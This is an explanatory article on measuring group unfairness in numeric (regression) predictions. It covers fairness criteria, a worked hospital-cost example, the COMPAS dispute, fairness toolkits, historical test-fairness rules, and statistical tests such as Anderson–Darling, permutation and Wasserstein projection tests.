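# Measuring How Unfair Numeric Predictions Are to Different Groups

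## Numeric predictions and three meanings of group fairness

In machine learning, group fairness concerns whether an automated system treats groups of people differently. Researchers have mostly studied systems that choose from a short list of answers, such as release or detain, or hire or reject. Many other systems predict a number on a continuous scale, a task called regression. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2025) still described fairness in regression as under-explored.

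Numeric predictions are common all the same. A car insurer predicts what a driver will cost in claims and sets a premium from the answer. A bank uses a model to decide how much a customer may borrow on a card. A health system predicts next year's medical costs and offers extra help to the patients with the highest predictions. All three have caused public arguments. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, list unexplained differences in insurance premiums by race, gender and birthplace, as well as complaints from Apple Card users that women were getting lower credit limits than men. (An official investigation of the Apple Card did not find proof of sex discrimination.)

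The medical case is the best documented. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool, used at a large academic hospital, that predicts a patient's total medical spending for the coming year. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predictions for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

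### Basic terms

A *group* is a set of people who share a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. The *error* is the prediction minus the true value, so a positive error is an overprediction. Whether an overprediction harms someone depends on how the prediction is used. An insurer that overpredicts a driver's claims charges the driver too much, but a patient may be assigned a nurse because the hospital overpredicted their costs.

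A group's *distribution function* gives, for each value, the share of the group at or below it. If the function for men's premiums equals 0.7 at $1,200, then 70% of men pay $1,200 or less. Two groups with the same distribution function have the same average, spread and extremes. Comparing only their averages is a much weaker test. If every woman has a credit limit of $5,000, while half of men have $1,000 and half have $9,000, the averages are equal even though the two groups are clearly treated differently.

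P-values and effect sizes are easy to confuse. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not differ. An *effect size* measures how large the difference is. Suppose premiums have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of $100 in each of two groups, and the average premiums in a sample differ by $2. With 1,000 people per group, the p-value is about 0.65, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 people per group, the p-value drops below 0.00001, but the effect size is still $2.

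### The three criteria for a yes-or-no output

Most definitions of group fairness are versions of three criteria. Let G be a person's group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", which is to say that knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. The bar | means "among people with the same".

In an invented example of how the criteria work, a lender has 100 older applicants, 60 of whom would repay a loan, and 100 younger ones, 40 of whom would. Its model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, whatever their age. It therefore approves 56 older applicants (48 who would repay and 8 who wouldn't) and 44 younger ones (32 who would repay and 12 who wouldn't).

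**Independence**, also called statistical or demographic parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group: Ŷ ⊥ G. For a yes-or-no output this comes down to equal approval rates,

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

The lender fails, with 56% against 44%.

**Separation**, also called equalized odds, requires predictions to have the same distribution among people with the same true outcome: Ŷ ⊥ G | Y. It yields two equations, one for people who would repay (y = 1) and one for people who wouldn't (y = 0),

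P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b).

The lender passes, since the rates are 80% and 20% in both groups.

**Sufficiency** swaps the roles of prediction and truth. Among people with the same prediction, true outcomes must have the same distribution in every group: Y ⊥ G | Ŷ. Again there are two equations, one for approvals and one for rejections,

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = b).

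The lender fails this one too. About 86% of its approved older applicants would repay (48 of 56), compared with 73% of the younger ones (32 of 44).

Whether the lender is fair depends on what the complaint is. Independence appeals to people who think that both groups have an equal claim to credit, or who distrust the record of who "would repay" because past discrimination shaped it. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, justify separation by horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the respect that matters should be treated alike. They argue that without sufficiency, the same score stands for different real risks in different groups. Decisions based on the score are then less justified for one group, and a decision-maker has a reason to consider group membership directly. The lender can't avoid choosing among the criteria by building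 a better model, because no model meets all three when the groups' true outcomes differ.

### The three criteria for a number

None of the symbols above depends on Ŷ being a yes or a no. As *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) sets out, independence in general means that the prediction is equally likely to land in any given set of values, whichever group a person belongs to. For a numeric output, it is enough to check every cut-off t:

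- Independence: P(Ŷ ≤ t | G = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | G = b) for every t. The two groups' distribution functions of predictions coincide. The share of women with premiums of at most $800 equals the share of men, and likewise at $801 and at every other price.
- Separation: P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y, G = b) for every t and every true value y. Among patients who go on to cost $12,000, predictions have the same distribution in both groups, and the same holds for patients who go on to cost $3,000 or $40,000.
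- Sufficiency: P(Y ≤ t | Ŷ = ŷ, G = a) = P(Y ≤ t | Ŷ = ŷ, G = b) for every t and every prediction ŷ. Among patients with a predicted cost of $12,000, true costs have the same distribution in both groups.

Separation is more demanding for a numeric score than for a yes-or-no decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that if a score satisfies separation, so does any yes-or-no decision made by applying a cut-off to it.

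Separation is also much harder to check when the outcome is continuous. The lender's test took two comparisons of rates, but a continuous outcome has infinitely many true values to compare at, and hardly any two patients cost exactly $12,000. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) explain in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* that the rates become continuous density functions, which an auditor has to estimate or assume a shape for. A common shortcut is to compare only averages, such as the average prediction among people with similar true values. Steinberg and colleagues warn that this can miss real harm, such as one group's predictions being more scattered than the other's.

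The hospital tool roughly satisfies sufficiency, at least for averages, when cost is the true value. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But the hospital wanted to find sick patients, and cost was only a stand-in for sickness. The same scores fail badly when health is the true value, because at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

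The reason is that $1,801 less per year is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. Separation and sufficiency both take the true value as given, so an audit that uses a bad stand-in for it can clear a model like this one.

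### How unfair, and on what scale

A small p-value is enough to flag a model as unfair, but it doesn't measure how unfair the model is. Gursoy and Kakadiaris, who had built a test of whether prediction errors have the same distribution in every group, acknowledged this limitation and left measuring the extent of unfairness to future work. A regulator comparing two models that both fail the test can't tell from the p-values which is worse, since a tiny difference between groups in a huge sample may produce the smaller p-value. Elzayn and Goldin argue that because a model can rarely satisfy every fairness criterion perfectly, designers and regulators need to know how much unfairness of each type it produces. How to measure unfairness in regression was still an open question in August 2025, when *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness* (2025)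 called for better ways of assessing it.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris wanted a measure that is standardizable, generalizable and interpretable. They did not define these terms, so some interpretation is needed.

A *standardisable* measure has one scale with fixed end points, so a given score means the same thing in every setting. Some existing measures are standardisable, including one proposed by Steinberg and colleagues that runs from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (maximally unfair). For independence, it is the fraction of the uncertainty about a person's group that the prediction removes.

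A *generalisable* measure works across tasks, units and kinds of group. An average gap in dollars does not, since a $900 gap would be very large for annual car premiums but almost negligible for house valuations, and would have no meaning for exam scores. Some measures are also limited to certain kinds of group. *FairReweighing* (2025) notes that the separation measures of Steinberg and colleagues do not apply when the protected attribute is continuous, such as age in years.

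An *interpretable* measure describes a harm that a reader can picture, such as "Women pay $140 a year more than men with the same claims." Most people can't picture the harm in "The prediction removes 30% of the uncertainty about sex." These properties are hard to combine because the obvious way to get a common scale is to remove the dollars, and a measure without them tends not to describe a harm that a reader can picture.

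### A worked example

The example from here on is an invented hospital model that predicts each patient's medical cost for the coming year. Patients with higher predictions get extra care, so overprediction benefits a patient and underprediction hurts them. The patients fall into two groups of equal size. True costs in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of $2,000, and the mean is $10,000 in group A and $9,000 in group B.

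The model takes group membership as an input. For each patient, it predicts the average true cost of people in the same group with the same recorded characteristics. Its predictions therefore average $10,000 in group A and $9,000 in group B, and its errors average zero in both.

The model explains 60% of the variance in cost within each group. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, here 2,000² = 4,000,000. The predictions account for 2,400,000 of that, so their standard deviation is about $1,549. The other 1,600,000 is error, with a standard deviation of about $1,265. The calculation uses variances because standard deviations don't add up in this way. Predictions and errors also follow normal distributions, and within each group the errors are independent of the predictions.

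| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cost: mean | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| True cost: standard deviation | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Prediction: mean | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Prediction: standard deviation | about $1,549 | about $1,549 |
| Error: mean | $0 | $0 |
| Error: standard deviation | about $1,265 | about $1,265 |

If a patient predicted to cost $11,000 actually costs $12,300, the error is −$1,300, about one standard deviation. The patient had lower priority for extra care than the true cost warranted.

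The example is simpler than the real case. Real medical costs have a long tail of very expensive patients, as the jump from about $5,000 at the median score to about $35,000 in the top 5% suggests, and the developers of the real tool left race out of its inputs. The table also can't show why patients in group B cost $1,000 less. They might be healthier, or they might get less treatment for the same illnesses.

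## Why most measures were built for yes-or-no decisions and rankings

Researchers who work on numeric predictions have complained for years that fairness research neglects such predictions. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) observed that most earlier work dealt with classification, or sorting people into categories, even though regression was widely used in practice. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) gave one part of its catalogue of methods to yes-or-no classification and another to everything else, from regression to language processing. *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems* (Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas, 2025) still found most research focused on classification, and *FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) said that no measure of group fairness in regression had been universally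 adopted. These are researchers' impressions rather than counts of papers.

The reasons are partly mathematical and partly to do with law, a famous dispute, and the data and software that researchers had available.

### Counting is enough for a yes or a no

The lender from the previous section approved or rejected 100 older and 100 younger applicants. Eight counts describe everything it did:

| | Older, approved | Older, rejected | Younger, approved | Younger, rejected |
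|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Wouldn't repay | 8 | 32 | 12 | 48 |

An auditor can check all three criteria from this table with simple arithmetic. Independence requires only the column totals, separation requires each group's shares within a row, and sufficiency requires each group's shares within a column. The results are all proportions, so they have no units and the difference between any two lies between −1 and 1. A 12-point gap in mortgage approval rates is arithmetically the same as a 12-point gap in hiring rates.

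Now suppose that the auditor has eight patients from the invented hospital model, four in each group:

| Group A: true cost | Group A: prediction | Group B: true cost | Group B: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,200 | $8,900 | $7,500 | $8,100 |
| $9,700 | $9,600 | $9,100 | $8,800 |
| $10,900 | $10,500 | $10,400 | $9,900 |
| $12,300 | $11,000 | $11,600 | $10,200 |

Independence now requires both groups to have the same share of predictions at or below every cut-off. At a cut-off of $9,000, one of the four predictions in group A and two of the four in group B are at or below it, a gap of 25 percentage points. At $10,250 the gap is 50 points, and at $11,000 it is zero. The lender's approval rates gave only one gap, but here the auditor has to decide whether to report the largest gap, the average gap or something else, and each choice is a different measure.

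No two of these patients had the same true cost, so the auditor can't check separation directly. The auditor could pool patients with similar costs, but the result can then depend on what counts as similar. Among patients with true costs within $500 of $10,000, there is one from each group, and the prediction is $300 higher for group B's patient. Within $1,000 of $10,000, there are two from each group, and the predictions average $700 higher for group A. With thousands of patients, the auditor could use narrow bands with many people in each, which would make the results less erratic, but someone would still have to choose the width.

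Berk and colleagues avoided bands by comparing every person in one group with every person in the other, giving more weight to pairs with similar outcomes. In their experiments on numeric data, a pair with identical outcomes got a weight of 1, and a pair whose outcomes were one standard deviation apart got about 0.37. This method also requires choosing how quickly the weight should fall as outcomes get further apart.

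### Rankings have no units either

A search engine or a recruitment site ranks people or things, and a ranking has no units. According to *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020), most early work on fair ranking looked at whole lists, for instance at whether each group gets equal exposure near the top. Other researchers split the list into pairs. For any two people, the model either ranks the right one higher or it doesn't, so an auditor can count the results as they would for yes-or-no decisions.

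This works even for the eight patients. In ten of the 16 pairs with one patient from each group, group A's patient had the higher true cost, and the model orders all ten correctly. In the other six, group B's patient had the higher true cost, and the model orders only four correctly. These rates, 100% and 67%, would be the same if the hospital recorded costs in euros or cents.

The ranking results would also be the same if the model had predicted $50,000 rather than $11,000 for group A's most expensive patient, since no two patients would change places. The difference may not matter to a hospital that takes patients from the top of the list, but it matters a great deal for an insurance premium, because the number determines what people pay.

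### Employment law and the COMPAS dispute

US employment law gave researchers a ready-made measure of unfairness. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The *four-fifths rule*, which developed around that law, uses an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. A ratio below 0.8 counts as initial evidence of discrimination. An employer that hired 44% of the women who applied and 56% of the men would have a ratio of 0.79, just below the threshold.

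Machine-learning researchers borrowed the four-fifths rule freely. Fairlearn's developers object in *Common fairness metrics*, part of their open-source toolkit's guide, that the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law, and that even there a violation doesn't prove illegal discrimination. A more basic problem for numeric predictions is that a salary or a premium has no selection rate unless someone first sets a passing score, as New York City's rule for hiring software does.

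The best-known dispute in the field was also about rates. It concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida. It reported that among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher-risk far more often than White defendants, which is a complaint about separation. The company behind COMPAS defended the tool on grounds of sufficiency, replying that Black and White defendants with the same rating went on to reoffend at similar rates.

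COMPAS scores have ten levels, but researchers usually group them into two. As Suárez Ferreira and colleagues describe, scores of 1 to 4 become "low risk" and the rest "medium–high", so a defendant who scores 5 is grouped with one who scores 10. Caton and Haas found that the number of fairness papers rose clearly starting in 2016 and 2017. COMPAS was probably one reason, and researchers who came to fairness through it started with a yes-or-no problem.

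### Benchmark data

Berk and colleagues studied regression, but four of their six datasets have yes-or-no outcomes: whether a person earns more than $50,000, defaults on a credit card, passes the bar exam, or commits a violent crime within two years. Their study included logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes. Only the other two datasets, on local crime rates and the length of prison sentences, have numeric outcomes.

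In the income data, a 1994 census extract known as Adult, the task is to predict only whether a person earns more than $50,000. Because this discards the actual amount, a model can be marked wrong for a $1,000 error near the threshold but right when it mistakes $60,000 for $300,000.

The crime-rate data, Communities and Crime, which Steinberg and colleagues also used to try out their measures, has a different weakness. Each row is a community, so the data can show whether a model's errors differ between places with different racial make-ups, but not how a model treats individual people. The dataset is also small, with only 1,994 rows against more than 32,000 in Adult.

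Researchers could often have chosen a numeric outcome instead. Berk and colleagues used law students' records to predict who would pass the bar exam, whereas Suárez Ferreira and colleagues give law students' grade averages as an example of a regression problem.

### What the toolkits offer now

Practitioners often measure fairness with free software packages, so they are unlikely to use a measure that the packages lack. The packages' current documentation covers regression unevenly.

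Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* lists two criteria for regression. It correctly defines the first, independence, as a condition at every cut-off. But Fairlearn's function for measuring how far a model departs from independence works only for classification. For regression, Fairlearn suggests comparing average predictions, which is a much weaker check. The second criterion, *bounded group loss*, requires the average loss (a penalty for error, such as the size of the error in dollars) to stay below a chosen ceiling in every group. With a ceiling of $1,000, a model passes even if its average error is $200 in one group and $900 in the other. Users can also calculate common error measures for each group and compare them.

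AIF360, which began at IBM, has more than 70 fairness metrics for classification, according to Suárez Ferreira and colleagues. Most of the named group measures in AIF360's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* compare selection rates or error rates. A general function also computes the difference between two groups on any metric the user supplies, which helps people who already know what they want to measure. To train a fairer regression model, AIF360's *demo grid search reduction regression sklearn* uses bounded group loss, with code from Fairlearn.

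Holistic AI's library offers much more for regression. Holistic AI's *Metrics* lists ten regression measures, one more than for yes-or-no classification. Some of them turn the numbers back into passes and fails. Holistic AI's *Regression* explains that one measure counts a prediction in the top fifth as a success by default. The library also gives each measure a "fair area", a range of acceptable values, and these ranges show the problem with applying a scale designed for rates to a quantity with units.

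The fair area for the difference between two groups' average scores runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The same range applies to the difference in selection rates, where 0.1 means ten percentage points. This range is reasonable for scores between 0 and 1, but for costs in dollars, 0.1 means ten cents. The hospital model fails because its average predictions for the two groups differ by $1,000, which is 10,000 times the limit. If the hospital recorded costs in millions of dollars, the difference would be 0.001 and the same model would pass.

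Two other measures in the list have no units, but they give opposite results for the model, so the user has to decide which to believe. The ratio of average predictions is 0.9, inside the fair range of 0.8 to 1.25. The difference divided by the standard deviation of predictions is about 0.65, far outside the limit of 0.1.

The R package fairmodels is a companion to dalex, a toolkit for explaining models. Its function in *Fairness check regression* uses probabilistic classification, following Steinberg and colleagues, to approximate independence, separation and sufficiency. Scores close to 1 mean little difference between groups. The developers label the function experimental. By contrast, the class in Lightning AI's *Group Fairness*, part of the TorchMetrics library, handles only yes-or-no problems. It converts continuous scores to yes or no using a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

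### Educational testing began with numbers

Fairness research began with numeric predictions. After the Civil Rights Act, critics asked whether standardised tests, which colleges used to predict applicants' future grade averages, discriminated against Black students. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how researchers in testing and hiring worked out many of today's definitions of fairness between 1966 and 1976.

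T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed the first formal measure of test bias in the 1960s. Her method is to fit one line that predicts grades from test scores for all students together. The test is biased for a group if the line's predictions are consistently too high or too low for its members. Suppose that separate lines for two groups would be:

- Group A: grade average = 1.0 + 0.002 × test score
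- Group B: grade average = 1.2 + 0.002 × test score

Students who score 1,000 go on to average 3.0 in group A and 3.2 in group B. If the groups are the same size and have the same spread of scores, the common line runs halfway between the two groups' lines and predicts 3.1 for both. At every score, its predictions are then on average 0.1 too high for group A and 0.1 too low for group B, so the test is biased against group B. If both groups had the same line, the test would count as unbiased, even if one group scored much lower than the other.

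Cleary's rule is sufficiency, as described in the previous section, applied to averages. It also gives the size of the bias in units an admissions officer understands, here a tenth of a grade point. Cleary applied it to the SAT at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

Robert Thorndike objected that fairness depends on how a college uses the scores. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in every group. The lender's ratio is 56/60, or 0.93, for older applicants and 44/40, or 1.10, for younger ones. The lender is too generous to younger applicants by Thorndike's rule, although it approves fewer of them.

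In 1971 Richard Darlington put the competing rules into a common form, using correlations (a correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line). Suppose that group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with the true outcome, and the test score has a correlation of 0.5 with it. The rules then demand different correlations between group and test score:

| Rule | Calculation | Required correlation |
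|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Thorndike | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score once the outcome is known (close to separation) | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No link between group and score at all (close to independence) | none | 0 |

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules conflict unless the test is perfect or the outcome is unrelated to group. His formula also exposes an awkward feature of Cleary's rule. If the test's correlation with the outcome drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the required correlation between group and score doubles to 0.8, so a worse test can be more closely tied to group membership and still pass. (Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the formula for Cleary's rule holds only when the quantities jointly follow a normal distribution.)

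Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that later researchers largely overlooked some of the insights from this period. One likely reason is that research on definitions of test fairness stopped soon after a journal devoted its whole March 1976 issue to the subject, long before machine learning researchers began studying fairness. Researchers had several incompatible rules and no agreed way to choose among them, and Thorndike and Robert Linn had pointed out that the choice depended on values. In 2001, Nancy Cole wrote that decades of research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

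The testing field had also been moving towards yes-or-no outcomes. Thorndike's rule is about who gets selected, and so are the rules that Cole, Linn and others described after him. From the late 1970s, specialists increasingly checked individual test questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. They looked at whether people of equal ability in different groups were equally likely to answer correctly.

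Machine-learning researchers were mostly working on classification, so they probably had little use for a theory of regression lines. They reinvented the rules about selection instead. The "equality of opportunity" that Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in 2016 is equivalent to a rule that Cole proposed in 1973.

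## Tests that say whether groups differ, but not by how much

Since 2022, researchers have proposed at least two statistical tests for numeric predictions. Gursoy and Kakadiaris test for *error parity*, which requires errors to have the same distribution in every group. Li and colleagues test whether groups have the same average prediction or the same average error. An auditor can use either test to check whether a gap is larger than chance would readily produce. Neither gives a usable measure of the gap's size, although Li and colleagues' test includes a distance that looks like one.

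### The error parity test

The auditor first chooses how to calculate errors. The simplest choice is the prediction minus the true value. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also suggest squaring the errors, so that large ones count for more, or dividing each error by the true value to get a percentage.

The definition of error can change the test's result. Suppose a hospital model predicts exactly 90% of every patient's true cost. Every percentage error is −10%, so the model passes. But if true costs average $10,000 in group A and $9,000 in group B, the errors average −$1,000 and −$900, so with enough patients the model fails when errors are measured in dollars. Gursoy and Kakadiaris advise auditors to repeat the analysis for every plausible definition and report all the results.

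Next comes the k-sample Anderson–Darling test, which compares any number of groups (k) at once. Let Fᵢ be the distribution function of errors in group i, nᵢ the number of people in that group, and H the distribution function for everyone together. The test statistic is

A² = Σᵢ nᵢ ∫ (Fᵢ − H)² / (H(1 − H)) dH.

The formula squares the vertical gap between each group's function and the common one, then averages over the range of errors. Dividing by H(1 − H) gives more weight to gaps at the extremes. At the median, H(1 − H) is 0.25, but at the 1st percentile it is about 0.01, so a gap of the same height counts about 25 times as much there. Gursoy and Kakadiaris preferred this test to the better-known Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is less sensitive to extreme errors and needs more data.

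A² can't be used to measure unfairness because it grows with nᵢ. If the auditor copied every record ten times, the groups would be as far apart as before, but A² would be ten times larger. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem when comparing errors between high-, mid- and low-tier devices. It uses the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of the errors, and reports an effect size, ε², which is the test statistic divided by one less than the number of observations. Because of this division, ε² doesn't grow with the sample. However, ε² has no units, and because it is based on ranks, it can miss a difference in spread.

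If the Anderson–Darling test finds no significant difference, Gursoy and Kakadiaris declare the model fair. If it finds one, they use *permutation tests* to learn what differs. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

With the eight patients from the previous section, the auditor can do this by hand. Their errors average −$275 in group A and −$400 in group B, a gap of $125. There are 70 ways to split eight errors into two groups of four, and 52 of them give a gap of at least $125 in one direction or the other. The p-value is 52/70, or 0.74. Larger datasets have too many splits to list, so the auditor makes several thousand random shuffles instead.

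Gursoy and Kakadiaris run this test on four properties of the errors: the mean, the variance, the skewness (whether one tail is longer than the other) and the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). In their example of credit limits, a higher mean error for men indicates that men get more generous limits than women. If the means are equal but men's errors have a higher variance, some men get much more credit than they should and others much less.

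### Five forecasts of COVID-19 cases

Gursoy and Kakadiaris tried the method on five forecasts of weekly new COVID-19 cases in US counties during 2021. Four came from single institutions, and the fifth was an ensemble that combined forecasts from many teams. They labelled a county White if non-Hispanic White people made up a larger share of its population than of the country's (slightly under 60%), which gave 2,494 White counties and 648 non-White ones. They used percentage errors because counties vary so much in size, and excluded a county's data for any week in which it had fewer than 100 new cases. This left at least 44,000 predictions for each forecast.

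All five forecasts failed the Anderson–Darling test at the 0.01 level. The differences in mean error were also significant for all five:

| Forecast | Mean error, White counties | Mean error, non-White counties | Standard deviations | Gap in means ÷ pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | −9% | −6% | 40% and 46% | 0.07 |
| Facebook | −30% | −16% | 39% and 46% | 0.34 |
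| Johns Hopkins University | 0% | 6% | 59% and 112% | 0.08 |
| University of Virginia | 0% | 3% | 55% and 66% | 0.05 |
| Ensemble | −10% | −6% | 33% and 36% | 0.12 |

The last column shows a standardised effect size, which can be calculated from the published figures. For the ensemble it is only about 0.12. If the errors were normally distributed, a randomly chosen prediction for a non-White county would have a higher error than one for a White county about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Facebook's gap is almost three times as large by this measure, but the test result is the same.

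The p-values don't even rank the differences by size. The difference in variance was significant for the ensemble, whose standard deviations differ by 3 percentage points, but not for the University of Virginia, whose standard deviations differ by 11. This is probably because the Virginia errors include far more extreme values, so random shuffles often produce large differences too. Similarly, the kurtosis of the Johns Hopkins errors was 940 in White counties and 1,550 in non-White ones, but the difference was not significant even at the 0.05 level. Gursoy and Kakadiaris reasonably take this as a warning against trusting observed differences without a test. They also acknowledge that most of the significant differences in variance were rather small and might not matter.

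For three of the five forecasts, average errors were closer to zero in non-White counties, but errors were more scattered there for all five, so it isn't obvious which counties had the worse forecasts. Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2024) later examined the same collection of forecasts in *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models*. They also found statistically significant differences, with larger errors often associated with minority groups and less urban areas.

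The p-values in the original study probably overstate the evidence. The same county can appear up to 52 times, and infections tend to rise in neighbouring counties at the same time, so the 44,000 predictions contain much less information than 44,000 independent ones would. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) note in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* that standard resampling methods can fail when outcomes depend on one another.

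Unequal spreads cause trouble as well. Shuffling mixes all the errors together, so the shuffled groups have similar spreads even if the real ones don't. In the Johns Hopkins forecast, the non-White counties had almost twice the standard deviation but only about a quarter of the predictions. With those figures, chance gaps in the mean are about 35% larger than the shuffles imply, and a test designed to raise false alarms 1% of the time would raise them almost 6% of the time. (The Johns Hopkins gap is large enough to survive this particular correction.)

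*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) recommends *studentising*, which means dividing the gap by its standard error (the typical size of a chance gap) in the real data and again in every shuffle. In simulations in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the ordinary test for a difference in means gave too many false alarms, while the studentised test gave about the right number. Studentising matters for error parity because the auditor runs the permutation tests only after finding that the distributions differ.

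### The Wasserstein projection test

Li and colleagues compare averages instead of whole distributions. In their test, the auditor keeps the model fixed and finds the smallest change to people's recorded characteristics that would make the model count as fair, for instance by giving both groups the same average prediction. Each person stays in the same group. Like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line, this is a projection, because it moves the observed data to the nearest data for which the model is fair. The test statistic, T, is the average squared distance that people's data have to move.

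A linear model multiplies each characteristic by a coefficient and adds up the results. For such a model and equal average predictions, the formula in the paper simplifies to

T = p_A × p_B × (gap in average predictions)² ÷ (sum of squared coefficients),

where p_A and p_B are the two groups' shares of the sample.

Suppose an insurer charges $300 a year plus 5 cents for every mile driven. Groups A and B are the same size, and group A drives 2,000 miles more on average, so it pays $100 more on average. T is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 100² ÷ 0.05², or 1,000,000. Its square root is 1,000 miles, which makes sense because the gap would close if everyone in group A drove 1,000 miles less and everyone in group B drove 1,000 more.

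Now suppose the insurer records distance in thousands of miles. The coefficient becomes $50 and nobody's premium changes, but T drops to 1. T can also stay the same when premiums change. If the insurer charged 50 cents a mile, the gap would be $1,000 instead of $100, but T in miles would still be 1,000,000, because the same change in driving would close the gap.

The p-value doesn't have this problem, because the sum of squared coefficients cancels out when Li and colleagues calculate it. But they also used the projection with data on Boston house prices to rank the characteristics that would have to change to equalise average predictions between areas with high and low pollution, and units do affect this ranking. In a linear model, each characteristic's contribution to closing the gap is proportional to its squared coefficient. Measuring a characteristic in larger units raises its coefficient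 and can move it up the list.

The test's main advantage is speed. In simulations with a linear model, it took an average of 2.66 seconds per experiment, against 35.92 seconds for a permutation test. It also had higher specificity, meaning that it flagged fair models less often. But it was slightly worse at detecting real gaps in small samples, and matched the permutation test only at about 130 people. Both results could arise because the test is more cautious, which would make it raise fewer false alarms and miss more real gaps. Li and colleagues repeated each simulation only 100 times, so small differences in specificity are uncertain.

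They also tested six models that predict Portuguese secondary-school students' final grades, from 0 to 20, without using gender as an input. All six had a significant gender gap in Portuguese, and none had one in maths. Four of the twelve results show how little this reveals about size:

| Subject and model | Average prediction for girls minus boys | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, linear regression | 0.38 points | 0.02 |
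| Portuguese, lasso | −0.07 points | 0.01 |
| Maths, linear regression | −0.09 points | 0.71 |
| Maths, support vector regression (polynomial) | 0.17 points | 0.08 |

The smallest gap has the smallest p-value, even though 0.07 points on a 20-point scale is unlikely to matter to any student. The p-value may be low because lasso, a form of linear regression, shrinks its coefficients towards zero. Its predictions then vary less from student to student, which makes a small gap easier to detect.

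### Large samples, small samples

Suppose that an update to the invented hospital model leaves errors averaging $50 lower in group B than in group A. The errors' standard deviation is still about $1,265 in both groups. With n people in each group, the gap divided by its standard error is

z = 50 ÷ (1,265 × √(2/n)).

At the 0.05 level, a gap is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The same $50 gap gives a z of about 0.3 with 100 people per group and about 8.8 with 100,000.

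A small sample can also hide a serious gap. If the true gap were $300, a test with 100 people per group would miss it about 60% of the time. The hospital could then call its model fair under Gursoy and Kakadiaris's rule. This gives any company that wants to pass a reason to supply as little data as possible.

According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), one of the most widespread and problematic misinterpretations in the scientific literature is reading a non-significant result as "no difference". Such a result can mean that there is no meaningful gap, or that there is a gap but the data are too few or too variable to detect it reliably.

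Gursoy and Kakadiaris argue that their method works well even in small samples, since a permutation test can reach the 0.01 level with two groups of five. For a difference in means, though, it reaches that level only if every error in one group is larger than every error in the other. With four people per group, as in the table of eight patients, the test can't reach it at all. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes the same point about yes-or-no predictions, where a group can be so small that no observed disparity would be conclusive.

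### Equivalence tests

*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the entire population. However, an auditor can use *equivalence testing* to show that a gap is smaller than a stated tolerance, usually with a pair of one-sided tests known as TOST. The approach came from drug regulation, where a company may need to show that two products have practically the same effect on the body.

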